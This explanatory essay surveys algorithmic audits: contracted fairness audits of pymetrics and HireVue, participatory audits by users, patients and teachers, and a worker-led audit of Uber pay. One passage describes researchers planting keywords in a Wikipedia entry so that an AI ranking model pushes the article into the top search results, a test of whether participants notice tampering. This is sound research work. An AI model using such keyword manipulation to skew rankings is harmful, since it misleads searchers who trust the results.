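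Wilson and colleagues reply that US regulators do not recognise such combinations as protected groups. According to their paper, pymetrics was interested in exploring the issue, but could have faced legal disputes if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations. This may explain why the company would hesitate to change its models, but it is a weaker reason for the auditors not to measure the gap, particularly as they already had each player's gender and ethnicity.

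The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, argues that bias audits should cover disability as well as race, sex, age and combinations of these. The pymetrics auditors could not have compared pass rates for disabled people with the data they had, because the company's survey of players asked only about gender and ethnicity. The games had adjustments for players with colour-blindness or dyslexia, but the audit did not test whether these adjustments made the scores fair. Finding out might have required recruiting disabled volunteers, as Eticas did for its test of the face-scanning insurance assistant.

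Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, an organisation that offers a certification course for AI auditors. He told HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and its competitor HireVue were "a consulting gig" and not audits, because they lacked independent standards and certified practitioners, and their results went back to the company. The lack of common standards is a real problem, but his judgement seems too harsh on the pymetrics audit, which checked a definite claim against code and data and could have found it false.

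### How real applicants fared

The auditors checked a test that pymetrics ran before releasing a model, not what happened to applicants. The two are easy to confuse. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli said the audit was meant to make sure that the company's tests did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender, which sounds like a claim about outcomes for applicants.

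Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later examined outcomes in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Among applicants who stated their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above the threshold.

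But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, and opposite gaps at different employers can cancel out in the totals. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data had an impact ratio under 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The study also covered the combinations that the 2020 audit left out, and found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed the test for Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, since splitting people into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, with which all other groups are compared.

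These results do not show that the 2020 audit was wrong, because a model can pass on a pool of past players and then fail on actual job applicants, who may come from a different region or profession. Wilson and colleagues had recognised this risk but were partly reassured by the company's statement that it rechecked its models after release and replaced any that failed, though they had not audited those checks. Some of the failing positions may also have used customised models, or cut-offs different from the one in the study. A failed four-fifths test also does not prove that an employer broke the law. However, about 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think they have underestimated the problem. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

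The later researchers also needed pymetrics's permission, and their agreement, like the 2020 contract, gave the company 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential information. But the 2020 contract defined fairness as a property of models before release, while the later agreement let the researchers study how the models performed for different employers and carry out "various group-level analyses". The company's consent did not prevent an unflattering result once the researchers had records of real applications and a broad enough question.

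A legally required audit can be narrower still. When BABL AI, the firm of Lam and colleagues, audited the pymetrics platform under New York City's hiring law, it gave an opinion on bias testing that pymetrics had done itself. Its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) concluded that the testing and results met BABL AI's criteria in all material respects. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from several employers, which could hide the gaps they found.

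### The audit of HireVue

HireVue, whose customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs, assesses job candidates through video interviews and games. In 2019 AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil". The company says it dropped facial analysis from new assessments in 2020. It also hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine its software for bias.

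ORCAA worked very differently from the Northeastern team. It examined only one use of HireVue's software, a hiring test for early-career candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA interviewed HireVue's employees, customers, job candidates and experts on fairness, and listed concerns for the company to address. It did not inspect the code or the training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company had not restricted ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis it asked for, which would mean that ORCAA chose not to inspect the code.

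| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | how the company builds and tests its standard models | one hiring test for early-career candidates |
| **Method** | reading code, attacking the system with invented data, repeating the fairness test | reading documents, trying the software, interviewing people |
| **Job performance** | left out | examined by a second firm, Landers Workforce Science |
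| **Published** | report with one section removed, contract, work plan, budget, non-compete agreement | reports of both firms |

Interviews can reveal concerns that nobody would find by reading code for the four-fifths rule. One concern, which HireVue was still testing at the time of ORCAA's report, was whether a candidate's accent affected the scores. But readers learn less about whether the software is biased from a list of concerns than from a test, and if the provider runs the analyses, they have to trust the provider. The Northeastern team ran the analyses themselves, so they could say that a particular model passed.

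In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Several news outlets accused it of misrepresenting an audit of one hiring test. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning careful analysis into marketing. Using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is sound is called audit-washing. HireVue answered that the press release had mentioned the limited scope, that anyone could read the report, and that ORCAA itself had asked to concentrate on one use. ORCAA's report warned that it was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the work, whereas the pymetrics auditors had kept the right to speak about theirs. The public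 therefore heard about the HireVue dispute mainly from the company and its critics.

### What consent adds, and what an agreed scope takes away

An outsider would have struggled to test pymetrics. Matched inputs work well for CVs, but using them with pymetrics' games would require people or software able to play in a precisely controlled way. Even then, a researcher could not tell from a difference in scores whether the model had used an applicant's gender or only a style of play more common among men.

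The Northeastern team could settle that point by looking at the training data. They could also establish that the standard code had no way to bypass the fairness test, and that the company's procedures left a gap that only human reviewers covered. They could not have learned either from outside scores, however many they collected. They could test what would happen if an employer cheated, without waiting for one to try it on real applicants. Because they had the data, they could also investigate a weakness in the company's methods and find that it made little difference to the result, whereas an outsider who knew of the weakness could only have reported a suspicion.

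All this evidence concerns questions the two sides had agreed on. Wilson and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that an audit needs a benchmark and that auditors should insist on a company stating its criteria in advance. Otherwise, the company could respond to a bad result by saying it had never promised to meet that standard. This is a good argument for writing down the promise before testing it, but it doesn't require auditors to test only that promise. The contract could have set the four-fifths rule as the standard for passing and still allowed the auditors to report the impact ratio for Black women, or to compare the predicted selection rates with those of real applicants.

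It is less certain that a company would sign such a contract. O'Neil told The Markup that ORCAA most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear that an audit will uncover a problem the company can't fix and can no longer claim not to have known about. A narrow scope reduces that fear, and some companies may not agree to an audit without one. Auditors who accept a narrow scope can still state prominently, next to the word "passed", which questions they agreed not to ask. The pymetrics report lists job performance and other definitions of fairness as exclusions in its opening summary, but it doesn't disclose until several pages later that the auditors had also agreed in advance not to examine combinations of race and gender.

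## Audits by users and decision subjects with researchers' support

Job applicants had no say in what the pymetrics audit tested, and some would probably have asked first about things it left out, such as fairness to disabled applicants. Supporters of participatory audits claim that people affected by a system notice harms that experts do not think to test for.

The claim has three premises:

1. Affected people know things about a system's effects that experts do not.
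2. Some method can draw this knowledge out of people who can't read code or run statistical tests.
3. Someone can check the result, so that a provider or regulator has a reason to believe it.

An audit can fail at any of these points. A patient may rightly suspect that a risk score works badly for people on low incomes but have no way to investigate. A workshop may produce a long list of harms that nobody checks.

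### Everyday auditing

Users sometimes start an audit without any help. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title term for users noticing, questioning and trying to understand a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases, including the complaints about Twitter's photo cropping. In another case, a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas". In a third, a technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns.

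Two well-known expert audits also began with the researcher's own bad experience of a system. Buolamwini started the work behind *Gender Shades* after face-analysis software failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Sweeney studied Google's ads after a search for her own name produced one that suggested she had an arrest record. Most users lack the training that let both researchers turn such an experience into a proper test.

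Insiders can miss problems that users notice immediately. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

An everyday audit has up to four phases. A user notices a problem, tells other people, and forms and tests explanations, often with their help. Finally, the company, the courts or the press may respond. Two of the cases show how important the testing is.

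From about 2011, small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Owners compared notes on Yelp's own forums and watched what happened to their reviews after a sales call. Reviewers posted new reviews to see which ones appeared. Other users suggested that Yelp's filter might instead distrust reviewers who had no profile picture, few friends or only a handful of reviews, and forum users never settled which explanation was right. Close to 700 lawsuits followed. None succeeded, and Shen and colleagues report that the case against Yelp failed for lack of scientific evidence.

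Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything saw the site turn their marks into a score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum to discuss this in, so they put warnings in the text of their reviews and tried other combinations of marks on their own. A researcher who had run into the same problem later confirmed it with a formal audit. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score, probably as an indirect result of the complaints.

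Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single example can prove from problems that need a comparison. Anyone could check the Booking.com complaint by filling in a form, and one photograph was enough in the Google Photos case because the software should never apply that label to a person. One couple's credit limits can't show that a lender discriminates against women, since the two partners may differ in some other way. The business owners in the Yelp case needed to compare hidden reviews at businesses that did and did not advertise, while allowing for other factors that lead the filter to hide reviews, and few groups of strangers could organise that on a forum.

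The 15 cases cannot be used to estimate how often users' suspicions are right. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and searched news and social media for the rest, so they would seldom have found a suspicion that nobody took up. They also count any act of noticing or questioning as auditing, so many of these cases are better described as the start of an audit.

Most participants in user-driven audits do very little testing. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examines how Twitter users divided the work in four cases. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, users in three of the four typically posted just one tweet, mostly to publicize the problem. The company or a public authority still responded in those three cases by auditing the algorithm. Users can evidently prompt an investigation by someone with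 better access without first proving the problem themselves.

### How IndieLabel scales up one person's judgement

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to let ordinary users make the comparison themselves. (This is Michelle Lam of Stanford University, not the Lam of BABL AI.) Their tool, IndieLabel, audits Perspective API, software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Publishers such as the New York Times and El País use Perspective API to flag comments for human review or to reject them.

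A user who wants to know where Perspective's judgement regularly differs from their own would normally have to rate thousands of comments. IndieLabel cuts this to about 20. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic.
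2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model that predicts how this user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user picks a topic from a menu or types in a list of words. A chart then shows where Perspective's scores on that topic agree with the user's predicted ratings and where they don't.
4. The user reads the comments behind the disagreements, selects examples, explains what is wrong with Perspective's scores and produces a report for the developer.

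An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The prediction relies on collaborative filtering, a technique that film-recommendation services also use. Perspective's training data contain individual ratings from many people. If a user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain earlier raters, the tool predicts that the user would also agree with them about other comments. It then audits Perspective against the user's opinion, looking for cases where the two differ.

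Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried the tool. The researchers had chosen Perspective partly so that they could compare the results with earlier expert audits. Those audits had found, for example, that it gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned race or gender or used phrases associated with African American English. The participants found the same sorts of problems. They also reported that Perspective missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed, problems that had received little attention. A later technical audit found that commercial moderation services also over-flag reclaimed slurs, so at least that finding doesn't rest only on the participants' judgement.

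This is good evidence that non-experts can find real faults and add to what experts have reported. It is weaker evidence that experts would have missed those faults, because the earlier auditors had their own aims and did not use the same tool for the same half hour. The predicted ratings also raise doubts, because the chart may show a disagreement only because the tool predicted the user's opinion wrongly. Users can catch this by reading the comments, but the predictions are likely to be worst for people whose views few earlier raters shared, and those people's knowledge may be the most useful to the audit.

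Participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI that developers should know about such differences and deliberately choose which position their system should reflect. Auditors can use IndieLabel to document both positions, but the developer still makes the choice.

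The method can work without the provider's consent if a third party obtains a suitable dataset, but users must then rely on public pressure to get anything changed. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version whose users can send reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a collection of known flaws. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool for auditing image generators. Users compare outputs side by side, discuss one another's findings and file structured reports for AI practitioners.

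### Patients and parents as auditors

The largest of these research efforts is PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies). Seven UK universities began the project in May 2024 with 25 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland, and planned for it to last nearly four years. It aims to build tools that let people with no AI background carry out audits themselves.

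The project started with SPARRA, NHS Scotland's hospital-risk tool. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops in late 2024. The researchers chose 12 of 96 applicants, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. The participants named possible harms, which the facilitators condensed into a list of seven. The harm that clearly came out as most important was inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources, which could delay a diagnosis.

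This harm was worth testing for, but it proved much harder to measure, and the participants needed a statistician's help. They suggested comparing the average SPARRA score of patients who had little access to resources with that of everyone else, using income or employment to tell the groups apart, but SPARRA's data include neither. The comparison could also miss the harm. Suppose that 30% of the patients with little access and 20% of the others will need emergency hospital care in the coming year. If SPARRA gives both groups an average risk of 20%, the comparison will show no difference, even though SPARRA underestimates the risk to the patients the participants were worried about. Comparing predicted with actual admissions in each group would reveal the error, once somebody had collected the income data.

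The project's 2026 study with 17 participants, by Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, added a second tool, the School Attachment Monitor. This University of Glasgow prototype analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Participants named impacts that are missing from existing lists of AI risks and harms. According to the University of Glasgow, some of the issues they raised did not seem to have occurred to the tools' developers. This supports the premise that affected people have relevant knowledge. However, an expert who looked closely at the tool might also think of impacts that are missing from a general list, and the workshops did not establish whether the impacts happen in practice.

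Participants again found measurement daunting, though step-by-step prompts and examples of existing measures helped. They also wanted audits to record benefits as well as harms, and to allow a third verdict for impacts that are neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. A third verdict suits mixed results, but a provider would probably much prefer "unclear" to "fail". Simpson, O'Hara and Fringi (2026), in *Creating an effective methodology for end-user engagement in AI auditing*, avoid the word "harm" because they consider it subjective. In their method for the project, auditors list "events" and can rate each one for likelihood, size and whether its effect is good or bad.

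### A planted error in search results

Rezk and colleagues, also part of PHAWM, hid a fault in a search engine before giving it to participants. This let the researchers see both what participants noticed and what they missed.

Each of the 21 participants attended one of three workshops, which lasted two and a half hours, and searched a copy of English Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", they first saw results from a simple keyword search, then the same results after an AI model had reordered them by meaning. On a standard measure of whether the most relevant results come first, where 1 is perfect, the keyword search scored 0.09 and the AI ranking scored 1.

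Participants found the AI ranking much better, but they noticed that it mostly listed dead European men, which the perfect score did not reflect. Rezk and colleagues take this as a sign that participatory audits reveal what the usual measures miss. Measures of relevance do miss such patterns, but researchers also have measures of how fairly a ranking treats different groups, and an expert who used one might have found the same pattern. Some of the participants' other concerns, such as the power of a few companies over what people read or the lack of any way to challenge a ranking, would be harder to quantify. When the researchers offered filters and an automatic "fairness" setting, one participant compared them to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

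The planted fault came last. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for Helen Keaney's biography. This exploited a known weakness in the AI model and moved the biography from 17th place into the top five in a search for Tylenol, a brand of painkiller. The researchers showed only five results, to make the odd one easier to spot. Participants still accepted the list at first, and became suspicious only after the facilitators had urged them several times to look more closely.

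Rezk and colleagues think the model's earlier success made participants trust it. This is plausible, but no group saw the manipulated list first, so tiredness or the novelty of the task could also explain the lapse. The researchers also did not try the same test on experts. Even so, people who had come to audit a system, and who had just criticised its bias, overlooked deliberate tampering. Lived experience gives people little help in detecting an attack on the software, although it does help them recognise harms that affect their own lives.

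### Teachers in Hawai'i and a workshop on queer communities

Auditors may need local knowledge. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and their teachers are quickly adopting generative AI. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, give the example of asking ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. The answer covered the islanders' initial welcome, the growing tensions and Cook's death there in 1779, but omitted his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

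The researchers held four workshops with 22 public-school educators on the island of O'ahu to design tools for auditing such answers. The educators wanted tools that identify an answer's sources, show whether the answer reflects Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic passages. A general-purpose tool might do some of this by linking to a web page, but the educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice.

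Zhao and colleagues say that the particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere, but they conclude more broadly that general-purpose audits often fail to account for local values and forms of knowledge. The Cook example supports this conclusion, since a reader who did not know the history would see nothing wrong with the answer. The workshops produced designs for auditing tools, but we don't yet know whether teachers could find more errors with such tools than without them, or would have time to use them.

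Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, moved further from any actual system. At an AI conference in 2025, 16 queer attendees split into four groups, each of which considered one hypothetical case:

- a therapy chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on users' disclosures
- a system that removes sexually explicit images
- a workforce that labels hateful content to train moderation software

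The groups had 30 minutes to sort possible harms into four types: harms from what a system produces (content), the behaviour it enables (conduct), the connections it makes or breaks (contact) and the terms it imposes on users (contract). They also traced each harm to a stage in the system's development. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group on image moderation, for example, asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. The therapy group also recognised that a chatbot might be worth the risks for a young person who cannot safely see a therapist.

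These are sensible concerns, but the exercise was not an audit because it examined no particular system. The participants worked in fields such as language technology and AI policy, so it also provides little evidence about people without AI expertise. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They also say they cannot show that their approach finds harms that technical audits miss, because they did not compare it with a non-participatory audit.

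### Asking users whether the system did what they wanted

A complaint about a chatbot is easier to check when it includes the conversation. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users submit a conversation with ChatGPT, say what they were trying to do and how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 US college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them.

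The average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students failed to achieve their goal in 23.1% of conversations. A company that looked only at ratings would have missed many of these failures. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single question and answer, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement could misread them.

The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23.1% is not ChatGPT's general failure rate. The researchers also counted a failure only if the student's own notes or rating indicated one. If ChatGPT gave a wrong answer and the student believed it, the conversation counted as a success. That rule may be right for learning what users experience, but an audit of accuracy would also need someone who knew the correct answers.

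### Which studies compared participants with experts

None of these studies gave the same system to a group of experts and a group of affected people and compared their findings. The closest comparisons are with experts' earlier work or with measures experts commonly use.

| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel (Lam and colleagues) | 17 non-technical users | find where a toxicity score departs from their own judgement | findings of earlier expert audits |
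| PHAWM, two predictive tools (Di Campli San Vito and colleagues) | 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents | name impacts and suggest how to measure them | existing lists of AI risks and harms |
| PHAWM, search (Rezk and colleagues) | 21 search users | judge rankings | standard relevance scores and a planted fault |
| Hawai'i (Zhao and colleagues) | 22 educators | design auditing tools | no expert audit |
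| Queer communities (Pranav and colleagues) | 16 conference attendees with AI backgrounds | identify harms in hypothetical cases | no expert audit |
| MonitrLLM (Ojewale and colleagues) | 26 students | report on their own ChatGPT use | no expert audit |

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give affected people and experts the same tool, information and time, mix their lists of suspected faults, and have a third group check each item without knowing who had suggested it. If affected people contributed confirmed faults that no expert had listed, this would support the central claim much better than another workshop would. Even if experts did equally well, participatory audits could still be worthwhile on grounds of fairness, because affected people may have a right to a say in how others judge a system that governs part of their lives.

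### Objections and replies

A fair criticism is that the participants seldom represent the people a system affects. Rezk and colleagues recruited through campus posters and mailing lists, and 17 of their 21 participants were under 35. The SPARRA researchers worked harder at diversity, but 12 volunteers able to attend several two-hour workshops are unlikely to include many of the patients most often in hospital.

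The usual reply is that discovering a harm doesn't require a representative sample. One worshipper can point out that a mosque is not a church. The IndieLabel results support this, since 17 people raised problems that earlier audits had largely overlooked. This reasoning doesn't hold when participants rank harms or set the pass mark, because a different dozen people might choose differently. None of these studies was large or representative enough to show how common a harm is.

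The work also takes time and is often unpaid, as when everyday auditors test companies' products for free. The Eticas Foundation objects that end-user audits, like bounty challenges, shift the burden of auditing onto individuals. Participants in the PHAWM studies received £40 a workshop, or £16 to £20 an hour. The 26 MonitrLLM students received only a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards, so at least 20 got nothing. Better pay would answer the complaint about unpaid work, although Shen and colleagues warn that rewards could weaken people's own motives for taking part. Pay wouldn't remove the burden on teachers, who already lack the time to check what AI tools give them.

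A provider may also dismiss participants' reports as anecdotes. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community auditors of public-sector AI, partly answers this objection. It found that participants applied their ideas of fairness consistently and adjusted them to the case, rather than judging arbitrarily. But they did not always prioritise the biases they recognised, and people can be consistent and still wrong about how a system works. Testing each anecdote as a hypothesis would be a stronger reply. IndieLabel comes closest to this, because a user can look for the same pattern across thousands of comments. The SPARRA workshops stopped before testing, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

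The most serious objection is that participation may give people little real power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a US policy analyst, described a "ladder of citizen participation" that ranks arrangements by how much control they give the public, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation on a middle rung and called it tokenism, because officials can listen to people and still ignore them. Mona Sloane and colleagues have made a similar criticism of AI projects, using the term "participation-washing". *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) summarises the critique as communities supplying data or legitimacy and getting no real influence or benefit in return.

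Common practice strongly supports the critics' view. In a survey of AI practitioners reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Most outside involvement consisted of testing a prototype (42%) or its usability (41%), and when developers involved people earlier, they only consulted a few.

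The research projects do better than this, but not by as much as the word "participatory" suggests. SPARRA's participants had a real say in the audit because they decided which harm mattered most. In the search study, the researchers chose the queries, and in the queer-communities workshop, the organisers wrote the cases and assigned them to groups. None of these studies gave participants the power to require a provider to act on what they found. In response, Michelle Lam proposes that platforms let users audit a system before release, when a report can go straight to developers who can still change it. That would make reports more useful, but developers could still ignore them.

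Mushkani sets a more demanding test for inclusion in an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. Affected people or front-line staff must have a documented way to influence decisions about the system, and user testing alone does not qualify. NHS Scotland could give SPARRA's participants that kind of influence by agreeing in advance to either collect the income data they asked for or publish its reasons for refusing.

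## Audits led by communities and workers

In the workshops with patients and teachers, researchers chose the system and then recruited participants. A drivers' union or a prisoners' rights group can instead start with a complaint its members already have about a particular system, and the members know what they would do with proof. If the group sets the aims and the provider hasn't agreed to the audit, the audit is both participatory and adversarial.

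Evidence for these audits is hard to get. A driver whose pay fell last week can't tell whether other drivers' pay fell too or the week was just quiet. The company has the records that would settle this, but little reason to share them.

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, used data protection law in their study of Uber. For two years they worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, runs the organisation. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that he had earlier campaigned successfully for Uber to treat its drivers as workers rather than as self-employed. According to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*, the organisation wants workers to pool their data and use it in collective bargaining.

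### How the drivers got their records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them by making a data subject access request. People in the UK have the same right. An auditor can't use this right to get other people's data, but people can request their own and donate it to the auditor.

Users can donate data without making a legal request, by sharing screenshots or installing a browser extension like the one in the MonitrLLM study of ChatGPT, but these methods capture only what appeared on the user's screen. A legal access request covers more because the company has to supply data from its internal systems, which may include scores and labels that the user never sees.

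For the Uber audit, the process went as follows:

1. Each driver signed an affidavit that allowed Worker Info Exchange to make the request and receive the reply.
2. Uber sent 40 to 45 files per driver, most of them tables from different parts of its systems.
3. The researchers worked out what the columns meant, using Uber's guidance document and drivers' weekly earnings reports, and checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers.
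4. They wrote a program that cleaned and combined the files on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office. Before the researchers took any data away, they removed names and replaced each driver's ID with a code that only the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace.
5. They pooled the results, which covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

The files still included the fare each passenger paid, which drivers badly wanted to know. Uber had stopped showing it to them and had banned them from asking.

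Getting replies to data requests could be difficult. Fortune (2020) reported a drivers' union's complaint that Uber "always blocks the process" and would not accept collective requests. Uber told the Guardian that its privacy team worked hard to provide the data people asked for. In April 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to tell drivers more about how their software allocated work and set pay. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"* describes the case, which the fund helped to finance. Binns and colleagues warn other researchers that companies often respond only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and suggest working with a specialist organisation that can handle both.

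### What the drivers wanted to know

Uber used to set UK fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors it doesn't disclose. Its share therefore varies from trip to trip.

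A few months after the change, 15 drivers met to discuss charts that the researchers had made from drivers' data. A researcher and an organiser led the session. One driver recalled a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32, and many doubted that Uber still took only 25%. Some suspected that the app offered them fewer jobs if they turned down badly paid ones. Others blamed longer waits on the recruitment of new drivers.

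Drivers also cared about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, in a case that went to the UK Supreme Court in 2021, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. Drivers called the tribunal's version on the chart "the real line", and the researchers decided to report pay under both definitions.

The final audit covered how much drivers earned per hour, how Uber and the driver split the fare, how long drivers waited between jobs, and how well a driver could predict a trip's pay. The audit is close to the definition of a community-led audit, although the researchers helped set the aims and did the analysis themselves.

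### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

The researchers compared hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing with pay in the year after. They also compared how the fare was split under the old fixed commission with how it was split on all later trips. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, but are before subtracting fuel, insurance and drivers' other costs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
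| Pay per hour logged in and available (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour from accepting a job to drop-off (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but 3% on Uber's. The ratio of the two pay figures suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and about 53% after it. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits between jobs, and a small part came from lower pay for driving.

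The change in pay also varied between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay across all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, although £1.45 is less than the £3.14 in the table. They probably adjusted only the whole-sample figures for inflation. If so, these drivers lost more than £1.45 an hour in real terms.

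Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company has said. But Uber now kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 per hour of driving, up 38% from £8.47. The £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, so it is a poor baseline for judging dynamic pricing.

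The result on predictability is the weakest. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used it to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They concluded that what drivers had learned about trip pay might no longer help them.

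Other scores in the same table don't fit this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. It is hard to see why trips from 2017 would predict dynamic pricing better than trips from 2022. A change in Uber's record-keeping might explain these scores. A model can fail badly when the meaning of a column in the data changes, and at least one column did change around this time.

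Uber replied that it did "not recognise the figures" and, according to the BBC, called some of the claims "totally false". In a statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. Uber also pointed out that drivers see their likely earnings before accepting a trip and get a weekly summary of how the fares were split. Neither shows a driver what share Uber took of a particular fare.

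### What volunteers' records can and can't prove

Uber decided what went into the files. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the column that had held the passenger's fare contained something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for the year before the change. The files also had no trip number to connect a fare with the driver's payment, so the researchers had to match the two by time. They checked their reading of the fare column with drivers, and in the older files the commission always came to the correct 20% or 25%, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the data.

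Company records are also harder for the company to dismiss than drivers' memories. But they show what the pay algorithm produced, not how it works, so nobody can tell from them why two drivers received different offers. They also don't show what drivers did while waiting, and a driver who had a rival's app open may have lost less than the Uber data suggest.

The volunteers may not be typical of Uber drivers in the UK. They were 258 of about 100,000, and all had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against the company's pay system. Their ages and gender were roughly in line with other figures for drivers, but they could still have been unusually dissatisfied. The replies in the study arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing had begun, so some drivers may have signed up because their pay had dropped. That would exaggerate the share who lost out, even though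 the researchers compared each of the 114 drivers with their own earlier pay. On the other hand, the 114 exclude anyone who had already quit, perhaps because of low pay.

The records are good evidence that many of these drivers earned less and that Uber took more than half of some fares, but we can't infer from them what proportion of all UK drivers earned less.

They also don't prove that dynamic pricing caused the loss. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. This matters particularly because longer waits account for most of the fall in pay, and the drivers blamed the waits on recruitment. Uber may still be responsible, since it doesn't pay for waiting time and so loses little by having too many drivers on the road. But in that case, returning to the old pay formula would not shorten the waits.

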